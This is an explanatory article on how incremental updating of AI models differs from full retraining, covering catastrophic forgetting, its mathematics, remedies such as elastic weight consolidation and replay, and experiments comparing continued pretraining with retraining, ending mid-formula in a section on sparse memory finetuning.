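# Incremental learning and full retraining: do they differ in safety?

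## What is being compared: adding to a system and replacing it

Developers keep changing AI systems after they release them. A language model goes out of date, makes mistakes that users report, or lacks a skill that customers want. Its developer can respond with incremental updating, which trains the existing model further, or with full retraining, which trains a new model from scratch on old and new data to replace the old one.

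Cost is a major factor in the choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. It describes updates after release as a way to keep large models up to date without repeating the long first stage of training.

The choice could also matter for safety. A developer who has tested the old system wants to know how far those results apply to the new one and, if the old system had a fault, whether the update removed it or only hid it. The developer can't answer either question without knowing what changed, and everyday descriptions of AI updates are vague about that.

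### From training to release

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units, called nodes, that pass numbers to one another. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between nodes. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training adjusts them. For a language model, a program gives the network some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions, the network's knowledge, skills and habits are all stored in the same large set of weights.

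A developer starts with a network whose weights are random and pretrains it on billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. Developers combine it with reinforcement learning, in which good outputs earn a numerical reward and bad ones a penalty. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests mostly at this stage. Throughout the process they save checkpoints, which are files that hold every weight at one moment, so that they can copy that version of the model, test it or go back to it.

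Users rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, filters, web access and other software. A developer can change a system substantially without changing any model inside it.

A developer usually trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it. Freezing means that the weights stop changing, so conversations with users don't alter them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that because the weights are frozen, evaluators test the same model that is released, and their results hold until the next version. To produce that version, the developer runs a separate round of collecting feedback, training, testing and releasing.

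### Three kinds of updating

In-place updating trains a model's existing weights further on new data, changing their values. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as updating the pretrained weights from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀. For GPT-3, this changes up to 175 billion weights and produces a new 350-gigabyte checkpoint for every variant. A developer can repeat the procedure many times. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught Qwen3 models twenty facts one after another, writing each into weights that the earlier facts had already changed.

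Additive updating freezes the existing weights and stores what is new in added parts. The added part may be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that are trained. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual kind. For a weight matrix W₀ in the model, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the output for an input x becomes W₀x + BAx. Training changes only B and A. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect.

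LoRA saves space because its matrices are thin. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while a pair of LoRA matrices of rank 4 (12,288 × 4 and 4 × 12,288) holds about 98,000. Hu and colleagues used adapters of this rank on two types of matrix in GPT-3, which cut the storage needed for each variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An added part can also be a document database or a text file instead of weights.

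In full retraining, developers train a new model on both the old and new data, then replace the old model with it. The new model starts from random weights, not from the old model's weights.

Fine-tuning changes a model's existing weights, and the old values are lost unless someone kept the earlier checkpoint. Only additive updates, such as an adapter or a notes file, leave the old weights unchanged. People often blur this difference by describing everything short of full retraining as adding new knowledge on top of old. Even careful texts blur it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions continual fine-tuning and access to external databases in the same sentence when it discusses updates after release, and then describes capabilities as accumulating across rounds of training.

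Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. The usual term is continual learning, which means learning from a sequence of experiences while trying to avoid catastrophic forgetting, a large and fast loss of earlier performance. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats "incremental learning" as a synonym and covers both methods that limit how much existing weights change and methods that freeze the original weights and add new ones. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), continual learning means a frozen core plus a small trainable addition, so the term covers only additive updating. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026) contrasts training every parameter with "frozen training", which fixes most parameters and trains a few. Frozen training is additive if the trained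 parameters are new, but it is an in-place update, however small, if they belonged to the old model, as when a developer trains only its last two layers.

A model's behaviour can still change even when its original weights do not. LoRA adds the term BAx to the output for every input, old or new, while the adapter is switched on. The method itself does not limit how much can change, since, as Hu and colleagues note, training with LoRA roughly converges to training the original model as the rank grows. Additive updating does make the change reversible, because removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. That protection covers only the frozen weights. If a developer trains the same adapter on one task and then another, the second round updates the adapter in place and can change the values learned for the first task.

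### What changes, and when it changes

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions about AI systems that "keep learning": which part of the system changes, whether it changes before release or during use, and what method drives the change. Discussions of these systems often conflate the first two questions, but the answers to all three vary independently, as the examples below illustrate.

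| | Before release | During use |
|---|---|---|
| In-place updating | The developer trains the old weights further, tests the result and ships it | The weights shift while the system serves users |
| Additive updating | The developer ships the old model with an adapter or a document database | The assistant writes to a memory or a notes file as it works |
| Full retraining | The developer trains a successor from random weights | No practical case, since a run of weeks or months ends in a new release |

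For learning during use, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), distinguish three levels:

- Within a session. The system takes in information over the course of one conversation and responds differently because of it. The next session starts afresh.
- In an external store. The system writes information somewhere outside the model and reads it again later. Chatbot memories belong here, as does retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and puts the passages it finds in front of the model.
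- In the parameters. Experience after release modifies the weights themselves, or the way the system's components connect, and the change lasts.

A system with none of these mechanisms is frozen. Pacchiardi and colleagues define this formally using an internal state z, which stores the effects of past interactions. The system draws its answer to a request x from a probability distribution that depends on both z and x. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same request gets the same distribution for every user on every day. At each of the three levels z changes, so the same distribution is no longer guaranteed.

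Learning within a session leaves no lasting update. Learning in an external store is additive updating during use, and learning in the weights is in-place updating during use when it changes weights the released model already had. None of the levels covers the table's "before release" column, because Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning and new releases, which lack continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. A finding about fine-tuned releases may still be relevant to a system that learns in use, but that relevance needs a separate argument.

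The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by contrast, defines continual learning as changing the model's weights. It excludes memory and document retrieval because they only add to the model's input. Fazl Barez wrote that account and also co-authored the three-level scheme, which suggests how unsettled the term is.

Some training doesn't fit neatly into either training before release or training during use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from use of the current checkpoint, adjusts all the weights, and runs the result through its test suites. If it finds no significant regression, it releases the new checkpoint, which can happen as often as every five hours.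 Each checkpoint is formally an ordinary release because it passes tests before it ships. But the training signal comes from use, and an outside evaluator might have less than a working day to examine any one version.

### Hard cases

A company can build a new release by further training a shared base, a pretrained model that serves as the starting point for several versions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by continuing its pretraining on data made up mostly of code and then applying reinforcement learning. Relative to Kimi K2.5, this is in-place updating, even though customers saw a new product. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Composer 2.5 builds on the same open checkpoint, but that leaves its immediate starting point unclear. Cursor may have trained Composer 2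 further, or it may have started again from the Kimi checkpoint, in which case nothing Composer 2 learned was passed on through the weights. Neither would be full retraining, so a claim about an update has to name the version the update started from. Cursor may soon provide an example of full retraining, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company is training new models from scratch.

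Under the definitions above, a model that starts from an existing model's weights is an incremental update, however much further training it gets. *CHERRY* (2026) makes roughly the opposite claim about a Korean language model. Its developers built a 48-layer network out of a 24-layer seed model and continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens until, they report, they had overwritten every weight. Cosine similarity to the seed fell below 0.35. (The measure is 1 for two sets of weights that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.) They call the resulting weights independent, but the similarity figure is weak support for that. Two unrelated random sets of a billion weights, centred on zero, would typically score within a few hundred-thousandths of zero, so a score of 0.3, for example, would still be a clear trace of the seed. Distance between weights also doesn't measure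 how much of the old behaviour survived.

Developers often merge a finished adapter into the main model so that it adds no running time. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes computing W′ = W + BA once, where W is the original weights and BA is the adapter, and shipping only W′. The training was additive, but merging makes the update an in-place one, because the shipped weights differ from the old ones. Someone who has only W′ cannot tell which part of it was the adapter, since infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same sum. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the original weights. This works, up to rounding error, if the developer kept BA and has not trained the merged weights since. After further training, the subtraction leaves all the later changes in place.

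An assistant that keeps a notes file is updated additively during use, in an external store. If it writes down a user's preferences on Monday and reads them back on Friday, it may act differently even though the model's weights have not changed. Hou and colleagues place such files in the "harness", the software layer around the model, along with libraries of reusable skills and the rule files that developers edit in coding tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that the harness is much easier to correct than the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This advantage has limits, because some stores hold numbers instead of text, and the contents of a store can move into the weights. MemoryLLM, a system in the survey by Hou and colleagues, attaches a pool of numerical memory entries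 to a fixed model and updates them as it runs. SKILL0, another system in the survey, first gathers skills in an external library and then trains selected ones into the weights, after which deleting the library entry no longer deletes the skill.

The last case is a model trained from scratch on its predecessor's outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, with the older model as "teacher" and the newer as "student". If the student starts from random weights, no weights carry over and the case counts as full retraining. But the student may still learn to imitate the teacher's errors and habits from the training data, so anyone who relies on a clean break has to check the data as well. Many distillation projects do not start from random weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000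 examples from leading ones, which is an in-place update of the student.

### Four properties, and no single scale of safety

Four properties bear on whether an update makes a system safer.

- Retention is the extent to which the new version still knows what the old one knew, can do what it could do, and refuses what it refused.
- Removability is the extent to which a developer can take a particular thing out of a system (a false belief, somebody's private data, a hidden bad habit) and show that it is gone, without damaging the rest.
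- Predictability is how well the old version's behaviour forecasts the new version's, case by case, before anyone has tested the new one.
- Auditability covers what an examiner can establish about a system by inspecting and testing it, and how long the finding stays true.

Retention and predictability are different properties, because an update can keep a system's total score the same while changing which cases it handles correctly. Suppose the old and new versions each pass 90 of 100 safety tests, but the new version fails ten tests that the old one passed and passes the ten that the old one failed. Each new failure is a negative flip, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. An operator who had learned where the old version was reliable would now be mistaken about those ten cases.

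"Safer" has no single meaning across the four because a gain in one can be a loss in another. Entries in a notes file are easy to remove, but each new entry can shorten the time an audit stays valid. A model that nobody updates is as predictable as a model can be, but it keeps every fault it shipped with. People also need different things from the same system. A hospital that has checked an assistant against its own procedures will care most about predictability, while a person whose medical records are in the training data will care about removability. No experiment can determine how much of one should be given up for the other.

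The sharpest conflict is between retaining old behaviour and being able to remove it. A method that makes old behaviour hard to lose protects well-taught refusals and hidden faults equally. Whether strong retention improves safety therefore depends on what was in the old system, which the developer may not know.

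## Interference: why new learning changes old behaviour

An in-place update can change old behaviour unintentionally, because training on new material adjusts the same weights that store what the model learned earlier. Interference is a change in behaviour on old inputs caused by learning new ones. Catastrophic forgetting is its extreme form, but interference can also be harmless or even helpful.

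*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment with which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the score was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero.

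People forget too, but more slowly. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers' memory of the original pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise and again saw an abrupt loss. Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in networks of several types and sizes.

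French traces the effect to the way a network stores all its knowledge in a single set of shared weights. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise, or apply what it learned from one input to similar inputs it has never seen. A network that generalises can't easily change its answer to one input without changing its answers to others.

### The effect of one training step

Suppose a model has learned task A and now trains on task B. Each task has a loss, a number that measures the model's error on it. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Call A's gradient a and B's gradient b. A training step on B moves the weights a small distance against B's gradient, so the change in the weights is Δw = −ηb, where η is the step size. A small change Δw alters A's loss by roughly a·Δw. Substituting for Δw gives:

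change in A's loss ≈ −η(a·b)

The dot product a·b multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is positive, both tasks push the weights in similar directions and a step on B also improves A. If it is negative, the step makes A worse.

Once the model has fully learned A, A's loss is at a minimum and its gradient is zero, so this formula predicts no interference at all. The next term in the approximation then matters:

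change in A's loss ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

H is the curvature of A's loss, a matrix that records how sharply the loss bends upwards in each direction the weights can move. At a minimum of A's loss, this term is never negative, so a small step on B can harm A or leave it unchanged but can't improve it. The harm grows with the square of the distance, so the first steps do little damage and later ones add more. It also depends on direction, since a long move does no harm if A's loss stays flat along the way, but even a short move can do severe damage where the loss rises steeply. French describes "weight cliffs", places where a tiny movement destroys earlier learning.

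### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and Task B is to output 0 for (0.6, 0.8). The loss is the squared difference between the output and the target.

Training on A moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The model then outputs 0.6 on B's input, where it should output 0. Training on B corrects this by moving the weights to (0.64, −0.48), but A's output falls from 1 to 0.64, which raises A's loss from 0 to 0.36², or about 0.13. The curvature formula gives exactly this figure because A's loss here is quadratic.

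The weights (1, −0.75) satisfy both tasks, so the tasks don't conflict, and a model that trains on A and B together finds these weights. Training on B alone missed them because B's data contain no information about A. B's gradient changed both weights, although lowering w₂ alone would have been enough to fit B.

Full retraining avoids interference as joint training does here, by including the old and new data in one run. This protects only the behaviour that the data represent. If the developer leaves A out of the retraining data, nothing in the training teaches the new model to output 1 for A's input.

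Alternating between the tasks also helps. Each further round of A and then B multiplies the gap between A's output and its target by 0.36, the squared cosine of the angle between the two inputs. The gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.13 after the second round and to about 0.05 after the third. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) prove a general version for linear models. Learning a task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it, and alternating between two tasks brings the weights towards a joint solution at a rate that depends on the squared cosine.

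Evron and colleagues also show that learning a second task leaves the first intact, whatever the targets, only if the angles between the tasks' inputs are all 0 or 90 degrees. After a single pass through both, partial overlap does the most harm. These results assume that one set of weights of limited size can fit every task. Without the limit on size, similar inputs that need different answers can do even more harm. If B's input were (0.8, 0.6), closer to A's, learning B would leave A's output at 0.36 instead of 0.64. A language model may face this kind of problem when a dangerous request it has to refuse shares most of its words with an innocent one it has to answer.

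Whether A counts as forgotten in the original example depends on the measure. According to French, early studies counted a pattern as forgotten if any output was more than 0.5 from its target, so an output of 0.64 would have counted as remembered. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. They found that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly, although later work showed that some losses are more severe. A model that no longer shows a behaviour may therefore retain most of what it needs to produce that behaviour.

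### Four remedies and their costs

One remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered for old tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation. While the model trains on B, it minimises:

B's loss + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after learning A, λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was to A. The estimate comes from the Fisher information, which equals the curvature of the loss near a minimum. The penalty therefore approximates the harm in the second formula above.

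In the two-weight example, A's loss is steep along w₁ and flat along w₂. The penalty therefore holds w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ free, and training on B finds (1, −0.75). If the penalty protected both weights equally, with the same strength as B's loss, training would stop at (0.82, −0.24), where A's output is 0.82 and B's is 0.3. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this pattern in larger networks, where protecting every weight equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning B properly.

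They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. Ordinary training never produced an agent that could play more than one game, and the total score across all ten stayed below 1. Agents trained with elastic weight consolidation learned several games, but did worse than ten separate networks would have. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit-recognition part of this work, in a paper of the same title, and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but makes new tasks slightly harder to learn.

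The method needs three stored numbers for every weight, which for a model the size of GPT-3 would be 525 billion. It also rates each weight separately, so it misses cases in which changes to two weights cancel out. With the example's tasks in reverse order, B comes first, and the starting weights (0, 0) already satisfy it. Training on A with the penalty for B, at λ = 1, then ends at about (0.74, 0), which satisfies neither task. The solution at (1, −0.75) does no harm to B, but the penalty treats the move there as damage. The method can also underrate weights that matter. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only in directions that their estimate marked as irrelevant, the agent played worse, and they concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights didn't matter.

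Replay mixes examples of A into the training on B. In the example this amounts to joint training, and it reaches (1, −0.75). Replay requires keeping the old data and using computing time to train on it again. Privacy rules or licences may forbid keeping the data, and a company that builds on another firm's open-weight model usually has the weights but not the data. A developer can train a second model to generate imitations of the old examples, though *Three types of incremental learning* (2022) notes that this model is also hard to train incrementally. The paper also suggests that a small sample of old data may be enough, since keeping a skill is easier than learning it.

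A developer can also use distillation, which penalises the updated model wherever its outputs differ from the old model's on a chosen set of inputs. If that set includes A's input, the example again ends at (1, −0.75). If the developer has only B's input, the old model's output of 0.6 conflicts with the new target of 0. Weighting the two equally leads to (0.82, −0.24), the same poor compromise as the uniform penalty. Distillation requires running a second model throughout training, and how well it works depends on the chosen inputs.

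Replay with correct answers has an advantage over distillation when the old model had faults. It trains the model towards what the old model should have done, so it can repair a fault while protecting the old model's other behaviour.

The fourth remedy gives new material its own part of the network. Progressive networks, for example, add a new subnetwork for each task and freeze the earlier ones (surveyed in Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*). In the example, the weights (1, 0) stay frozen and an added part contributes (−0.36, −0.48) when the input belongs to B. A's output remains exactly 1. But if the system mistakenly sends A's input through the added part, the output falls to 0.64, as it did with in-place training.

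Additive updating of this kind avoids interference in shared weights, but somebody or something must then route each input to the right part. *Three types of incremental learning* points out that learning to do this incrementally is itself a continual learning problem. Each addition also takes up storage, although small adapters need little. If the parts are wholly separate, what the system learns from B can't help with A.

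*Three types of incremental learning* compares examples of all four remedies on images of handwritten digits. Training moved through five pairs of digits, with gradual transitions between pairs. In the easier test, the model was given the pair each image came from and had to choose between two digits, while in the harder test it had to choose among all ten.

| Method | Accuracy when the pair is known | Accuracy among all ten digits |
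|---|---|---|
| No protection | 97.2% | 43.1% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 98.6% | 42.7% |
| Distillation, using only new inputs | 99.4% | 41.4% |
| Replay of 1,000 stored images | 99.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate networks | 98.8% | Not possible without routing |
| Joint training on everything | 99.6% | 98.1% |

In the harder test, the penalty and distillation did no better than no protection, while replay came close to joint training. The penalty tested was a less computationally demanding method related to elastic weight consolidation, which would have taken too much computing time in this set-up.

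The ranking was different in another test in the same work, where a network learned to read digits under ten different scramblings of the pixels. Elastic weight consolidation reached 94.3%, slightly ahead of replay with ten stored images per digit (93.6%) and well above no protection (78.9%). Distillation scored only 62.2%, probably because images with a new scrambling are a poor guide to what the network did on the old ones. These tests all used small networks and simple images, so the percentages can't be applied to language models.

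### A theorem about learning without forgetting

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what a method would need in order never to forget. In their set-up, tasks arrive one after another. After each task, the method carries forward its current weights and can also carry forward any other information, such as importance scores or stored examples. Weights pass a task if they meet a set criterion, which can be almost any yes-or-no test. A method is optimal if, for any sequence of tasks from an allowed collection, its weights after each task pass that task and all earlier ones. It must also treat two tasks identically if exactly the same weights pass both.

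The two-weight example shows why such a method needs memory. Suppose an output passes if it is within 0.1 of the target. The weights that pass A form a strip, with w₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and w₂ free to take any value. The weights that pass B form a tilted strip, which crosses A's strip in a small region around (1, −0.75). To find that region, the method must store the shape of A's strip as well as its current weights, (1, 0), because many other tasks would have led to the same weights.

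Knoblauch and colleagues call the full version of this knowledge perfect memory. They treat two sets of weights as equivalent if both pass exactly the same allowed tasks. A method has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one set of weights from every equivalent group that passes all the tasks so far. This can take much less space than storing all past data.

An optimal incremental learning method provably has perfect memory under three conditions. Every solution it can reconstruct must pass the earlier tasks, the set of these solutions must only shrink as tasks arrive, and the allowed tasks must be varied enough that some sequence of them could single out any group of solutions. The third condition matters most, because if the next task could be almost anything, the method can't discard any solution that still works. If a developer knows that future updates will be similar to past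 ones, the method needs to remember less.

The claim about difficulty rests on a separate argument. An optimal method has to find weights that solve both the old tasks and the new one, which is at least as hard as deciding whether such weights exist. Knoblauch and colleagues cite earlier results that this decision is NP-hard if the sets of weights that solve each task can be any polytopes (flat-sided shapes) or any tropical hypersurfaces (surfaces made of flat pieces). No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

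They argue that even a linear model with a limit on its error meets this condition. This is doubtful, because each training example puts two linear inequalities on the weights, and linear programming can efficiently find weights that satisfy them all. The claim is more plausible for deep networks, whose solution sets have much more complicated shapes. The memory result doesn't depend on this claim.

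The theorem is a weaker case against incremental updating than it can sometimes seem, because full retraining must also find weights that pass every task at once. If that search is hard for an incremental method, it is hard for retraining too. Retraining has the memory if the developer kept the data, but so does an incremental method with the same data.

The theorem also doesn't predict how much any particular update will make a model forget. It concerns a guarantee over every allowed sequence of tasks, and a method without that guarantee can still work well on the updates a developer actually makes. But a developer who has lost the old data and makes no assumptions about future tasks can't get a general guarantee from a penalty, however well designed, and has to test instead. Knoblauch and colleagues also think their result explains why replay tends to beat penalties. The ten-digit test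 above fits that account, while the scrambled-pixel test shows that a penalty can be competitive when the tasks suit it.

Later theory suggests that revisiting old material helps a great deal. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves, in a different formal setting, that the memory a continual learner needs grows in proportion to the number of tasks. It also gives a method that needs far less memory if the learner can go through the whole sequence several times, and the number of passes grows only logarithmically. Evron and colleagues find a similar contrast in linear models. A sequence that presents each task once can lead to almost total forgetting, even though one set of weights would solve every task. When the same tasks repeat in a cycle, forgetting shrinks towards zero.

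### Forgetting in large pretrained models

The early experiments used small networks with no prior training. But French reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained networks on random samples from a highly regular domain, catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning in that domain. The new examples probably required little change because they resembled what the networks had already learned. Today's language models start from far broader pretraining, and Bell and colleagues cite evidence that they are less prone to catastrophic forgetting.

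Researchers have not settled how far this protection extends. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar where 23 researchers discussed the question. They agreed that scale and pretraining change the trade-off between keeping old knowledge and learning new things, but called for systematic studies of when scale is enough and when a model still needs explicit protection. Joost van de Weijer presented work on image generators in which small weight updates still caused catastrophic forgetting on all three of his team's measures. This fits the curvature formula, which suggests that a small update is not automatically safe.

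Researchers also disagree about where forgetting happens. A network turns an input into internal representations, which pick out useful features, before it produces an output. Some have argued that forgetting mostly affects the last step and leaves the representations intact. At the seminar, Gido van de Ven reported that the loss in representations can look small in absolute terms, but is usually just as catastrophic relative to what the network had learned from the task. If he is right, restoring the old outputs may take more than small adjustments to the final layers.

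Interference has become harder to measure as models have grown. McCloskey and Cohen could retest all 17 sums after every round, but a large model has too many abilities to retest them all, and the seminar's participants noted that evaluating an update can take more resources than the fine-tuning itself. They proposed smaller tests that still cover a broad range of abilities, and methods for inferring from changes in the weights or representations which knowledge is at risk. Developers could use such methods to decide where to look for damage, whereas they can use the interference formulas for this only on tasks whose data they still have.

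Some researchers no longer think the main goal should be to minimise forgetting. Christopher Kanan argued at the seminar that developers should instead maximise the competence a model keeps, and the help it gets with new tasks, for each unit of computing power. Martin Mundt pointed out that some knowledge ought to change, and gave the example of language models trained on books spanning 250 years, during which society and language changed substantially. Both points make sense for general usefulness, but an overall measure of competence could hide a serious loss of safety, because a refusal that matters once in a million conversations adds almost nothing to the average. One of the seminar's working groups said that losing facts, reasoning ability or core behaviours may matter to different degrees, and that there are still few large-scale comparisons of methods.

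## Retention of knowledge: updated models against retrained ones

Incremental updates can replace full retraining only if the updated model keeps enough of the old model's knowledge. Some experiments test this by training models both ways and comparing them on old and new text. Most study continued pretraining, a form of in-place updating that resumes the first stage of training on a large body of new text.

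### Continued pretraining against full retraining

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) pretrained two models, with 405 million and about 10 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection from 2020. They then updated both on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources. They also updated a copy of the smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German web pages, a much larger change in data. For comparison, they trained models from random weights on the old and new data together.

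Their method adjusts the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of pretraining, so a model that resumes training at the final rate adapts poorly to new data. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate back to its earlier peak and then lowered it again. This helped the models learn the new data but made them forget more of the old, so the researchers also mixed in old data, a technique called replay. Text from the Pile made up 5% of the SlimPajama update and 25% of the German one. This replaced new text, so replay didn't require more computation.

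| Model and new data | Training | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion, English | Update without replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Update with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Full retraining | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| 405 million, English | Update without replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Update with 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Full retraining | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
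| 405 million, German | Update without replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Update with 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Full retraining | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With replay, the updated models' average loss was within 0.02 of the fully retrained models' in every case. But they were consistently worse on old data, by 0.06 or 0.07, and slightly better on new data. A gap of 0.07 means that the updated model typically gave the correct next token about 7% less probability than the retrained model did.

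Forgetting explains only part of that gap. The 10-billion-weight model had a loss of 1.75 on the Pile before the update and 1.79 after it, while the retrained model reached 1.72, so nearly half the gap is an improvement that the updated model missed. Full retraining can also raise the loss. The small model had a loss of 2.17 on the Pile before any German training, and the model retrained on both languages had a loss of 2.26, probably because it had to fit two languages into the same number of weights.

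The English updates processed 300 billion tokens and retraining processed 600 billion, so updating halves the computation for a developer who already has the old model. Developers have since used similar methods on a larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, continued the pretraining of one of its models on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

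A developer may use the same update method for years, so a single update is a weak test of it. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of updates in *TiC-LM*, using 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion weights on the first snapshot, then on each later one in turn. They compared these with a series of seven models retrained from scratch at intervals of about two years, each on all the data up to that point.

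The table below gives results for the larger model. The first four columns of figures show how much higher the loss is than that of a model retrained in July 2024, so lower is better. The last column is the final model's average score on 22 general tests, where higher is better.

| Training | Web text from earlier months | Web text from the current month | Earlier NumPy manuals | Earlier PyTorch manuals | General tests |
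|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.054 | −0.020 | 49.6 |
| Updates with half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 50.1 |
| Half replay and a falling peak learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 49.3 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 50.6 |

Models updated with half old and half new data, and with a falling peak learning rate, almost matched the series of retrained models on old web text while using 2.6 times less computing power. Replaying old data helped far more than penalties did. Elastic weight consolidation cut the loss on old text only from 0.082 to 0.055, and distillation from the previous month's model had no effect.

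Two details of the design make the saving look larger than it would be for some developers. The retrained models were up to two years out of date when tested, which helps explain their worse results on current text. The 2.6-fold saving also comes from comparing the 440 billion tokens used for the whole run of updates with the 1.16 trillion used for all seven retrained models. The last retrained model used 220 billion, so a developer who needed a single model in July 2024 would have used half as many tokens by retraining. When Li and colleagues gave an updated model and a retrained one the same number of tokens, the retrained one still did better.

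Replay helped with the manuals for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, but hurt with those for PyTorch, a library from 2016, because the older snapshots contain little or nothing about PyTorch. No method of updating beat retraining on every test. Starting from an older model may explain some of the remaining gap. A model that began from the May 2013 version and trained on all the other months at once scored 49.9 on the general tests, against 50.6 for the model retrained from scratch. Repeated runs typically differ by about 0.3, so the 0.7 difference is only suggestive.

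Replay also uses computing power that could instead go towards a larger model. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) updated Llama-type models on 100 billion tokens in each of several languages. Increasing model size was a better use of computing power than a high share of replay, but a worse use than a small share. They also tested gradient alignment, which favours updates that push the weights in similar directions for old and new examples. Both methods made learning more stable, and the two worked together with almost no extra overhead.

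Ibrahim and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested base models, before any safety training, so their results may not hold for refusals.

### Changing only a small part of the model

Continued pretraining can change every weight, so it depends on replay to protect old knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) protected old knowledge by changing very few weights at a time. In their 1.3-billion-weight model, a memory table replaces part of one layer. The table has one million slots of 1,024 numbers each. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches, each of which finds the 32 slots that best match its current internal state, and uses a weighted mix of their contents.

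Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing those would damage unrelated abilities. Lin and colleagues therefore scored every slot i on each batch of new training text:

score(i) = (slot i's share of all lookups in the batch) × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

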